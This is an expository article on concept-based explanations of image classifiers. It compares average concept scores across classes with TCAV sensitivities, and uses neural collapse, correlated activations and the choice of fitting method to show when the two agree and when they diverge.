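# How concept activations are distributed across image classes, and what this shows about what a classifier uses

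## Concept scores and what it would mean for them to reflect causes

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one number for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra", "cab" or "cucumber". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process a picture in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the image's activations at that layer. The last layer produces one raw output per class, called a logit. The logits are then rescaled into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

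A layer's activations can run to thousands of numbers, none of which has a predefined meaning. Concept-based explanations try to describe them in words that people already use. For a photograph that the network labels "zebra", such an explanation might give a high value for "striped" and a fairly high one for "grassy". These values are called concept scores, or concept activations. Averaged over many photographs, both scores will probably be higher for zebras than for everything else. But zebras have stripes and are often photographed on grass, so both averages could be higher even if the network's decision ignored one of the concepts. The averages alone therefore don't show that the network recognises zebras by their stripes and by the grass.

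### Where concept scores come from

The best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), defines a concept from example pictures. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To define "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector, v, is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points to the striped side. The network needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search were enough for Kim and colleagues.

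Write h(x) for the activations of image x at that layer. The concept score is the projection of the activations onto the vector:

s(x) = v · h(x)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Some methods also divide by the lengths of both lists, which gives a cosine between −1 and 1. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and keeps separate activations for each, so there is one such product per patch. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) defines the score for each patch, and anyone who wants a single number for the picture has to choose how to pool the patches.

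The vector v can separate striped from unstriped images well without pointing accurately towards stripes. Training picks whatever weights best separate the two example sets, and part of that separation can come from cancelling out variation unrelated to the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this by inserting artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they knew the true direction. They compared the classifier's weights with a simpler vector: the mean activation of images with the concept minus the mean of those without. This difference was closer to the true direction at every convolutional layer of the network they examined, although the classifier's weights separated the images better.

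The choice of examples matters just as much. If most of the striped photographs show zebras and the random ones do not, v will point towards zebra features in general, and zebra images will score high because of how the analyst built the vector. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking all the examples from a single class, to keep other concepts out of the direction.

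A CLIP score needs no example pictures. CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions to give a picture and a fitting phrase similar encodings. The score is the cosine similarity between the encodings of the image and a phrase such as "striped". In *CLIP-QDA*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023) use a list of these scores as the only input to a small classifier. They concede that the raw values are hard to interpret.

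That design is one version of the concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts first and then predicts the class from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the original form, in which people label the training images with the concepts and one unit of the network learns to predict each concept. For photographs of 200 bird species, the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The prediction has the form f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept scores and f turns the scores into a class.

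Other methods look for directions first and name them later. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form, written here with h for the activations:

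a = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), and then ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to keep ĥ close to h while penalising non-zero entries in a. Entry j of a serves as a concept score, and column j of W_dec is the corresponding concept vector. A person names the concept after looking at the images that score highest on it. In CLIP's activations, Stevens and colleagues found an entry that was active for images of Rio de Janeiro's skyline, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana, and they called it "Brazil". Such a name may not fit every image that activates the entry.

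### Scores and sensitivities

A concept score locates an image along a direction. TCAV's main output is a different quantity, the sensitivity of a class's logit to movement in that direction. Let g_k be the part of the network that follows the chosen layer and computes the logit for class k. The sensitivity for image x is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [g_k(h(x) + εv) − g_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

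In words: push the activations a tiny distance towards "striped" and see how fast the zebra logit rises or falls. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it rises:

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

A TCAV score of 0.8 for stripes means that pushing the activations toward the stripes concept raises the zebra logit for 80% of the zebra photographs. The score doesn't measure how much the logit changes in each photograph, so it can't be read as the share of the decision that comes from stripes.

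Even a random set of pictures produces a vector and a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, using new random photographs each time, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ significantly from 0.5. In their zebra example, this test excluded a "dotted" vector that had scored high at one layer, and "striped" ranked first among the remaining vectors.

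The TCAV paper also reports a test in which the right answer was roughly known. The researchers wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions, and tested each network on pictures without captions. High accuracy on these meant that the network had relied on the picture. Accuracy and the TCAV score of the picture concept both stayed high for cabs, while for cucumbers both rose as the captions became less reliable. This result supports the method, but the test was small, and the captions were a much more clear-cut concept than most.

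Stevens and colleagues object that TCAV finds correlations and cannot confirm that a concept drives a decision. This seems right about the concept vector, which comes from comparing example pictures. The objection applies less well to the derivative, which measures how the later layers respond when the activations shift slightly along that vector. It remains unclear whether this shift amounts to adding the concept, such as stripes, and whether any real photograph would produce the resulting activations.

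An image's sensitivity can also be completely independent of its concept score. If only a linear step follows the chosen layer, the zebra logit is w · h(x) plus a constant. The gradient is then w for every image, so the sensitivity is w · v whether the photograph shows a zebra or a bus, even if the two images have very different concept scores. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) points out that, as a result, each TCAV run at the last layer of two common networks can only return 0 or 1.

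At other layers, counting signs is unreliable when a concept hardly matters, because the sensitivities are then close to zero and a slight change in v flips many of them from positive to negative. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that using more examples makes the vector more stable, but not necessarily the TCAV score. It replaces the count with a smooth function, Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets its steepness. A sensitivity near zero then contributes about 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. The paper also distinguishes whether the network encodes a concept, which is measured by how accurately a linear classifier can separate the example sets, from whether the prediction uses the concept, which is measured by the sensitivities. Readers of concept explanations often merge these two questions.

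### The class shift and the AUC

The class shift is the difference that prompted the tempting conclusion about zebras and grass. For the class "zebra" and a given concept it is

Δ = (mean of s(x) over zebra images) − (mean of s(x) over all other images)

Several explanation tools display the first of these two means. *ConceptScope* (2025) averages sparse-autoencoder scores over all the images of a class, and *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) lists the concepts with the highest averages over a sample of the class's images. The second paper's list for "caterpillar" contains "a long, green body", which describes the caterpillar itself, but also "a green, leafy base" and "a lettuce", which describe what caterpillars sit on or look like. These two concepts are similar to "grassy" for zebras.

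The size of Δ means little by itself, because doubling the length of v doubles Δ. Dividing Δ by σ, the standard deviation of the scores within the two groups, gives the standardised shift, d = Δ/σ. If the "striped" score averages 3 for zebras and 1 for other images, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, then d is 2.

A second measure ignores units altogether. Draw one zebra image and one other image at random. The AUC (area under the curve, after a graph used to assess diagnostic tests) is the chance that the zebra image has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither group tends to outscore the other, and 1 means that every zebra outscores every non-zebra. When both groups follow bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d/√2), which works out as follows:

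| Standardised shift d | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 |

When zebra images' scores are shifted up by one standard deviation, a randomly drawn non-zebra image still outscores a randomly drawn zebra image about one time in four. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be used to compare CLIP similarities, which often fall in a narrow range, with sparse-autoencoder scores, which are mostly zero.

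Other papers also use AUC but split the images differently. Pahde and colleagues compute it between images with and without the concept, and *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) uses it to find the labelled concept that best matches a unit of a network. These AUCs measure how well a score tracks its concept, whereas an AUC between zebras and other images measures how well the score tracks the class. A "striped" score could have a high AUC on one split and a low AUC on the other.

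The shift also depends on the comparison group. Zebras will have a large positive shift on "grassy" when compared with a collection full of kitchens and keyboards, but the shift might vanish when they are compared with horses and antelopes, even if the network, vector and zebra photographs stay the same.

The formula for Δ also does not include the zebra logit. Replacing every layer after h with new ones that ignore the "grassy" direction would not change the class shift at h.

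### Three places for a score in the causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) draw one for image classifiers in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, where objects, background and lighting cause the image, and the image causes the output. Anyone who has the network can run it to examine how the image affects the output. The arrows from the scene to the image represent how the world and the camera produce the image, which is much harder to know. A concept score can be placed at different points in this graph.

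| Source of the score | Causal graph | What happens if someone overwrites the score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | scene → image → scores → logits | The logits can change |
| The classifier's own layer | scene → image → activations → logits, with a side arrow activations → score | Nothing, unless the activations move too |
| A separate model | scene → image → activations → logits, with a side arrow image → other model → score | Nothing |

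In a concept bottleneck model, the concept scores are the classifier's only input, so the image can affect the decision only through them. But a unit labelled "striped" may also encode other information (leakage), so the classifier's reliance on that unit doesn't necessarily show that it uses stripes.

A concept score is computed from the activations of a layer in the classifier, so editing the score does not change those activations. Koh and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts concepts as a side task, in which editing the predicted concepts leaves the class prediction unchanged. Moving the activations along the direction v, however, may well change the output, because the later layers compute the logits from those activations.

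Concept scores computed by a separate model cannot affect the classifier's output. If CLIP rates a photograph as striped and another network labels it "zebra", that network did not use the CLIP score. *InterVLS* (2023) works around this by training a simple linear model to imitate the classifier's outputs from concepts that a CLIP-based method supplies. The linear model's weights show how its output depends on the concepts, but the original classifier may produce the same outputs in a different way.

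Whether a concept score can reflect a cause of the classifier's output depends on how the score is connected to the classifier, which the type of score does not determine. CLIP scores can be a classifier's whole input, as in *CLIP-QDA*, or they can come from a separate model that plays no part in the classification. In an intermediate case, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, fit a linear map from the classifier's activations to CLIP's encodings and compare the mapped activations with encoded phrases. The resulting score describes the classifier's own layer, but only as accurately as the map does.

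### Intervention, confounding and three causal questions

To intervene is to set something to a chosen value while cutting it off from its usual causes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard notation do(·) for this. Intervening differs from selecting cases that already have the chosen value. Selecting zebra photographs without grass yields many zoo enclosures, close-ups and dusty waterholes, whereas editing the grass out of a photograph changes only the grass, if the editing is good.

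Selection misleads when there is confounding, which means that two quantities are linked because a third affects both. Goyal and colleagues imagine a data set in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together, with a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that recognises bicycles without using cars. Removing the cars from the images barely changes its output, but many explanation methods could still name "car" as a reason for "bicycle". Zebras and grass are linked in a similar way, because grassland puts both in one photograph. When a separate model produces the concept score, the image itself is a confounder. It determines both the score and the classifier's logit, so the two can rise and fall together even though neither affects the other.

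With this vocabulary, the loose claim that a concept score "reflects a cause" breaks up into three questions, each with its own experiment.

One question is whether the concept in the image changes the score. We can test this by removing the stripes from an image, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the "striped" score falls. If it stays high, the score is responding to something else, perhaps the shape of the animal. This is a question about measurement, and it applies to any score, including one from a separate model.

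To test whether the scored direction changes the output, researchers keep the image fixed and move the activations along v or, in a bottleneck model, overwrite the score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual practice of setting the score to the 5th percentile of its observed values to mean "absent" and to the 95th to mean "present". A sensitivity is the limiting case of a very small move. At the other extreme, Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from the activations. A concept is necessary for a prediction if erasing it changes the prediction, and a set of concepts is sufficient if erasing all the others leaves the prediction unchanged. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) warn that an explanation can look correct even when its concepts are neither necessary nor sufficient.

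The answers to these two questions are independent. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, note that a classifier trained on a network's activations may pick up features that the network itself makes no use of. In that case removing the stripes would lower the score, and moving along v would do nothing to the output. Nor do two positive answers fix the effect of stripes on the prediction, since removing them from a picture changes the activations in many directions at once, and the effects could partly cancel. Goyal and colleagues measure the whole route from concept to output:

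CaCE = E[f(image) | do(concept present)] − E[f(image) | do(concept absent)]

where f is the classifier's output and E an average over images.

Experiments on the network can't show whether a concept causes the class label in the world, because that depends on the animals themselves. A horse painted with stripes is still a horse. Being a zebra causes the stripes, which in turn cause the pixels, and a classifier can use that link even though the stripes don't cause the label. Bjøru and colleagues distinguish the prediction, which the pixels always cause, from the true label, which they rarely cause. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee X-rays, where swelling might accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting a bottleneck model's mistaken score for swelling could still improve its diagnosis, even though causing swelling in a patient would not cause the disease.

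## Theory: why class members score differently on class-related concepts

The average "striped" score can be higher for zebra images than for other images because a larger share of zebra images show stripes, or because zebra images score higher even when both groups show stripes or neither does. Usually both are true, and simple arithmetic can separate how much each contributes to the difference.

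### Splitting the class shift in two

Suppose that people have marked every image in a collection as striped or not. Stripes are visible in 95% of the zebra images (in the rest the animal is, say, a silhouette at dusk) and in 5% of the others. With made-up mean scores, the collection might look like this:

| Images | Mean score with stripes | Mean score without stripes | Share with stripes | Overall mean |
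|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 0.9 | 0.4 | 95% | 0.875 |
| Others | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.23 |

The class shift is 0.875 − 0.23 = 0.645. If every zebra image scored like the average non-zebra image with the same stripe label, the zebra mean would be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. The prevalence part of the shift is therefore 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54, which comes only from the difference in how common stripes are. The remaining 0.875 − 0.77 = 0.105 is the residual part, which comes from differences in score between zebra and non-zebra images with the same label.

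In symbols, let p be the share of images with the concept, a the mean score with it and b the mean score without it, with the subscript z for zebras and o for the others:

Δ = (p_z − p_o)(a_o − b_o) + [p_z(a_z − a_o) + (1 − p_z)(b_z − b_o)]

The product before the square brackets, 0.9 × 0.6, is the prevalence part. The sum inside them, 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2, is the residual part. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any network, any score and any set of labels.

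The prevalence and residual parts can be calculated in more than one way. If we instead give the non-zebra images the zebras' scores, the prevalence part is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the residual part is 0.195. The two versions differ because stripes raise the score by 0.6 among non-zebra images but only by 0.5 among zebras. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition in economics, which applies the same algebra to wage gaps, has the same ambiguity.

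A prevalence part exists only if the concept is more (or less) common in the class and the score responds to it. The classifier does not have to use the concept.

The residual part has more varied origins. Some of it can be accurate measurement. A yes-or-no label gives the same value to a zebra that fills the frame and a striped cushion in the corner of a living room, but a good score should be higher for the zebra. The residual can also come from mistakes in the labels, or from the vector responding to other features of zebra images, such as the mane or the grass. In an extreme case, a "striped" score might detect zebras instead of stripes, giving 0.9 to every zebra image and 0.2 to every other image, whether or not it contains stripes. The shift would be 0.7, larger than before, and all of it would be residual. Researchers can measure the size of the residual part where images have concept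 labels, but the size doesn't show which of these origins it has.

### How training adds to the shift

The explanation so far applies to any network that registers stripes. Training the network to recognise zebras creates another reason for zebra images to score differently.

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Write h for the last-layer activations and w_k for the weight vector of class k, so that the logit of class k is w_k · h plus a constant, and write P_k for the resulting probability. For a zebra image, the loss falls fastest when h moves in the direction

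w_zebra − Σ_k P_k w_k

which leads towards the zebra weights and away from the probability-weighted average of all the weights. A small step of size η in this direction changes the image's concept score by

η [v · w_zebra − Σ_k P_k (v · w_k)]

Each product v · w_k is the sensitivity of logit k to v. A zebra image's score therefore rises whenever the zebra logit is more sensitive to v than the average logit. If the zebra sensitivity is 2 and the average is 0.5, a step of 0.1 adds 0.15 to the score. The same loss moves w_zebra towards the activations of zebra images and away from those of other images, so weights and class means approach each other. In a real network, training changes h only indirectly, by updating weights that all images share, so the formula gives the direction in which training pushes h, not the exact path h takes.

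Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe where this pressure leads. They trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image data sets, and kept going long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. In this late phase the last layer settled into a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse:

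- The activations of a class's training images gathered ever more closely around their mean, μ_c.
- The class means, measured from the mean of all images, μ_G, became equally long and as widely separated in angle as geometry allows. With C classes the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and −0.11 for ten.
- Each class's weight vector came to point in the same direction as its centred mean, so that w_c ≈ α(μ_c − μ_G), with one constant α for all classes.
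- The network's decisions came to agree with a simple rule: pick the class whose mean is nearest.

The alignment of weights with means matters most for concept scores, and Papyan and colleagues derive it from the first two properties. They start from a 1990 result by Webb and Lowe for a last layer that trains on fixed activations with squared error. The best weights are then

W = (1/C) Mᵀ Σ_T⁺

where the columns of M are the centred class means, Σ_T is the covariance of all the activations and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. Once the variation within classes has vanished, only the spread of the class means is left in Σ_T, which makes it M Mᵀ/C, and the formula shrinks to W = M⁺. Because the means are equally long and equally spaced, the pseudo-inverse of M is just a multiple of Mᵀ. The weights are then the centred means up to scale.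 A second theorem in the paper reaches the same conclusion for cross-entropy.

Now take any concept vector v at the last layer. The zebra logit's sensitivity is v · w_zebra, and after collapse

v · w_zebra = α v · (μ_zebra − μ_G)

The right-hand side is α times the amount by which the mean zebra score exceeds the mean score of all images. The class shift compares zebras with the other images, not all images, which for C classes of equal size only multiplies the difference by C/(C − 1). Neither α nor this factor depends on the concept, so in a fully collapsed network, class shift and sensitivity have the same signs and rank concepts in the same order. A positive shift on "grassy" would mean that moving the activations along the "grassy" vector raises the zebra logit. This is the best theoretical case for treating average concept scores as evidence of what a classifier uses.

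However, if all training images of zebras have the same activations, they also have the same score on every vector, whether or not there is grass in the picture. The 0.9 and the 0.4 in the table above would be the same number. The shift would still match the sensitivity, but the score would no longer measure the concept within the class.

In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) show why training leads to collapse in a simplified problem, where the earlier layers can give each training image any last-layer activations. They prove that, with cross-entropy and weight decay (a penalty on large values), the collapsed arrangements are the only global minima. At every other point where the gradient is zero, some direction still lowers the loss, so an optimiser that escapes these points ends in collapse.

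This simplified problem includes the labels but not the images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) point out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that collapse should then occur whatever the images show, and that Zhu and colleagues found support for this by training on random labels. A class of randomly chosen images contains about as many striped ones as any other class, so the prevalence part of its "striped" shift is close to zero. But its mean still moves away from the others during training, so its scores on any concept vector that isn't perpendicular to that movement will shift, and almost all of that shift is residual.

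Zhu and colleagues also fixed the class weights in the collapsed arrangement before training and trained only the rest of the network. This cut a ResNet18's memory use by more than 20% without lowering its accuracy. The class weights in such a network cannot have adapted to stripes or anything else, so only the earlier layers adapted.

### Earlier layers, new images and structure inside the classes

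The argument may not fully apply in practice. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 to 350 epochs (passes through the data) on classes of equal size, without the random crops and flips that most training includes. They measured the gathering around class means and the alignment with the weights on training images in the last layer, whereas analysts usually want concept scores for new images, often from an earlier layer.

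In the ResNet that Papyan and colleagues trained on ImageNet, the collapse can't have carried over in full to new images. The network passed 99.6% accuracy on the training images but finished at 64.45% on test images. If test images also sat close to their own class means, picking the nearest mean would classify nearly all of them correctly. Whether collapse generally extends to new images is unsettled. Yang and colleagues cite one paper that found it only on training images and another that found it on test images and even on new classes.

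Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, looked at the earlier layers of three kinds of network trained on five small-image data sets. Most layers showed some collapse, with more in deeper layers. The spread within classes shrank mostly in the shallow layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening through all the layers. On the simplest data sets, choosing the nearest class mean in a shallow layer reproduced the network's final answer. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, only the last layers did this, and the spread within classes didn't clearly shrink during training.

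These results make it likely that training also widens class shifts in the middle of a network. They don't show that the match between shift and sensitivity also holds there, because Parker and colleagues did not measure the alignment of weights and means. They probably could not have, since a middle layer has no single weight vector per class, only a gradient that differs from image to image. The study also used only training images, and squared error instead of cross-entropy.

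Concept information seems to survive better in the early and middle layers than at the end. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet and, after each epoch, fitted concept vectors for textures in each of its four blocks. The vectors got better at telling textured pictures from random ones as training went on, with jumps whenever the learning rate dropped. Textures were easier to detect in the early and middle blocks than in the last. "Wave" ranked first among the concepts in the first block and 32nd in the fourth, though "lined" stayed near the top throughout. These rankings measure how well the layers encode textures, not how far any class shifts on them.

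The collapse is less complete than it looks, even in the last layer. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane and dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on only the five merged labels. By the usual measures, the network's activations collapsed into five clusters, but the two original classes in each cluster still formed separate groups, even after 1,000 epochs. The researchers then clustered the activations to recover ten labels without using the original ones, and trained a linear classifier with the recovered labels. It reached more than 93% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten original labels.

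The original class acts as a concept here. Whether a picture shows a dog or an airplane doesn't affect the correct label, but a direction in the last layer still tracks it. A direction could likewise track grass in zebra pictures. The variation is small compared with the distance between classes, so it has little effect on the class shift, but a concept score may still vary with the concept within a class.

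### Shift and sensitivity with correlated activations

Outside a collapsed last layer, shift and sensitivity can differ completely, as a small model shows. Let the activations h have a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix S, and let the logit be w · h. The images with the highest logits, which the network places in the class most confidently, stand in for a labelled class.

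The covariance between the score v · h and the logit is v′Sw, which means multiplying w by the matrix S and taking the dot product with v. The variance of the logit is w′Sw. For quantities that jointly follow a bell curve, the mean of one is a straight-line function of the other:

mean score at logit ℓ = (v′Sw / w′Sw) × ℓ

Averaging over the images with the top logits replaces ℓ with its mean in that group, so the shift is proportional to v′Sw. The sensitivity is v′w, which does not include S, the matrix that describes how activations vary together across images.

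For an example with two activations, let the first measure stripes and the second grass. Each has variance 1, and because stripes and grass tend to occur together in the photographs, their correlation is 0.8:

S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], w = (1, 0)

The logit depends on stripes alone. Among the top 10% of images its mean is about 1.755, the mean of the top tenth of a standard bell curve, and multiplying by v′Sw gives the mean score on any vector v:

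| Concept vector v | Sensitivity v′w | v′Sw | Mean score in the top 10% by logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), stripes | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| (0, 1), grass | 0 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| (1, −1.25) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.53 |

The mean score over all images is zero, so the last column is the rise above the overall average. (Measured against the remaining 90% of images, as in the definition of the class shift, each figure grows by a ninth, and the grass shift is 1.56.)

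The grass score rises by about 1.40 although grass has no effect on the logit, because images with strong stripes also tend to have grass. The score along (1, −1.25) doesn't change, although moving the activations in this direction adds stripes and so raises the logit. High-logit images have both more stripes and more grass, and the two cancel exactly in this score. The vector (−0.5, 1) is perhaps the most troubling of the four, because its shift and its sensitivity have opposite signs, so someone who read the shift as a reason for the prediction would get the direction of the effect wrong.

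Shift and sensitivity are proportional for every v only when Sw is a multiple of w. This holds when all activations vary equally and independently, and also after neural collapse, where S has the same variance in every direction that separates the class means and the class weights lie among those directions. The proportionality in the collapsed layer is therefore a special case of the formula that depends on a very particular covariance.

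Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they interpret programs that decode brain signals. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses a method by Haufe and colleagues to find which brain areas contributed to a decoder's decisions. The method multiplies the decoder's weights by the covariance of the recorded signals and divides by the variance of the decoder's output. For a single logit, the result is Sw/(w′Sw), the factor in the straight-line formula. A map of these values shows only which signals rise and fall with the output, so a signal with zero weight can be prominent on it, as grass is in the example.

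More generally, Lemma 1 of *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) shows that a linear classifier's output can depend statistically on a concept score even when the classifier's weights are perpendicular to the concept vector. The output can also be independent of the score when the weights and the vector are not perpendicular.

For the first half, they take activations spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and use two of the coordinates as output and score. The two directions are perpendicular, but the squares of all coordinates add up to 1, so when the output is 0.9, the score must lie between about −0.44 and 0.44. The mean score is zero whatever the output is, and only the spread changes, so a comparison of class means would miss this dependence. For the other half, they construct activations in which the score is randomly positive or negative and the rest of the vector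 compensates, so that the output has the same distribution either way. With activations of length 1, this needs at least three dimensions. Without that restriction, the vector (1, −1.25) above works in two, since uncorrelated quantities that jointly follow a bell curve are independent.

Teneggi and Sulam call a concept globally important if the classifier's output and the concept's score are statistically dependent. By that definition, grass is important to the classifier in the example and (1, −1.25) is not, which is the opposite of the result from the sensitivities. They also define a conditional version of importance for correlated concepts. In their illustration, "stick" may be related to the prediction "dog" but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.

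### The fitting method can swap the two quantities

The vectors in the example were given. In practice, an analyst fits v to example pictures, and the fitting method makes v itself depend on the covariance.

FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, takes the mean activation of the concept pictures and subtracts the mean of the concept and random pictures together:

v ∝ mean(concept pictures) − mean(all example pictures)

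The FastCAV vector points in the same direction as δ, the difference between the concept mean and the random mean. A linear classifier can find a different direction. The Fisher discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, gives S⁻¹δ, where S is now the covariance within the example groups. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the discriminant agrees with FastCAV if both groups are normally distributed and the activations within them vary equally and independently. The support vector machine, the usual choice for concept vectors, gives the same solution as the discriminant computed on the examples closest to the boundary. In layers with far more dimensions than examples, these are most of the examples.

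Suppose now that the activations do not vary equally and independently, and that the example pictures have the same covariance S as before. The grass pictures differ from the random ones only in grass, so δ = (0, 1). The two methods then give different vectors for the same concept:

| Fitting method | Concept vector | Sensitivity | Mean score in the top 10% by logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (FastCAV) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.40 |
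| Fisher discriminant, rescaled | (−0.8, 1) | −0.8 | 0 |

The discriminant's score is the amount of grass minus the amount expected from the stripes. This makes it a better grass detector, because it removes variation unrelated to the difference between the example groups. High-logit images have no more grass than expected from their stripes, so the shift disappears. But moving the activations along the discriminant vector removes stripes as well as adding grass, so the logit falls even though the classifier ignores grass.

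In the algebra behind the table, substituting v = S⁻¹δ into v′Sw gives δ′w, the sensitivity along the difference of means. A shift computed with one kind of vector can therefore equal, up to a constant, a sensitivity computed with the other. Any comparison of shifts with sensitivities has to state how the analyst fitted the vector.

Pahde and colleagues built a similar case in two dimensions. The classifier's weights were (1, −1) and the concept direction was (1, 1), perpendicular to them, so the true sensitivity was zero. They then rotated a source of variation unrelated to the concept. As the angle changed, the sensitivity measured along the difference of means stayed at zero, but the sensitivity measured along the support vector machine's weights varied.

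Pahde and colleagues also tested this on three networks trained to sort cartoon birds into ten classes. Each class was defined by a single part, such as the wing or the beak, and all other parts varied at random, so a network could succeed only by using the defining part. A correct TCAV score therefore had to lie far from 0.5. The difference of means gave the greatest possible distance in all three networks, while classifier weights fell short in two. In the third, a ResNet18, every method got a perfect score, but visual checks showed that the vectors didn't pick out the relevant parts well, so a good TCAV score doesn't guarantee a good vector. They still recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present, which is the purpose of a concept score, and the difference of means for anything that changes activations.

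Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the discrepancy in ordinary use by comparing FastCAV with support vector machines on seven large networks. The average cosines between the two methods' vectors were between 0.81 and 0.90, and they conclude that the methods find similar directions and lead to similar explanations. For ladybirds, both methods ranked "polka dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged", and the researchers suspect that blades of grass in the pictures explain the result for "striped". This agreement is reassuring for the ranking of strong concepts, but less so for weak ones, because the two vectors in the table above give different results for both the shift and the sensitivity even though their cosine is 0.78, not far below these averages.

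### The concept vector as a random quantity

A different set of example pictures would have produced a different vector. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat v as a random quantity and work out its mean and covariance for the difference of means. With n₁ random pictures and n₂ concept pictures, whose activations have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂,

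mean of v = μ₂ − μ₁

covariance of v = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

FastCAV's vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, multiplied by n₁/(n₁ + n₂). Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, also approaches the direction of this difference when the groups are equally large and the penalty is strong.

The covariance formula shows why layers with many dimensions need many examples. If a layer has 1,000 independent activations with variance 1, and there are 50 pictures of each kind, the random error in v has an expected squared length of 1,000 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 40. If the true difference of means has the same squared length, the fitted vector will typically have a cosine of about 0.71 with the true direction. With 500 pictures of each kind, the cosine rises to about 0.95.

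Concept pictures are often scarce but random ones are easy to get, so Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, keep the concept pictures fixed and increase the number of random pictures, N. They prove that as N grows, the weights of a logistic regression converge to a fixed vector, with normally distributed errors whose variance is proportional to 1/N. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models, with N between 10 and 300, are consistent with this. In their comparison on tabular data, the difference of means was the most stable method for a given amount of computing.

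The sensitivity of a single image is a dot product with v, so its variance also falls as 1/N. For a fixed collection of images, the class shift is the dot product of v with a difference of class means, so its variance falls at the same rate. The TCAV score instead counts signs, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that its variance often stopped falling as N grew. They warn that one run might give 0.7 and the next 0.5.

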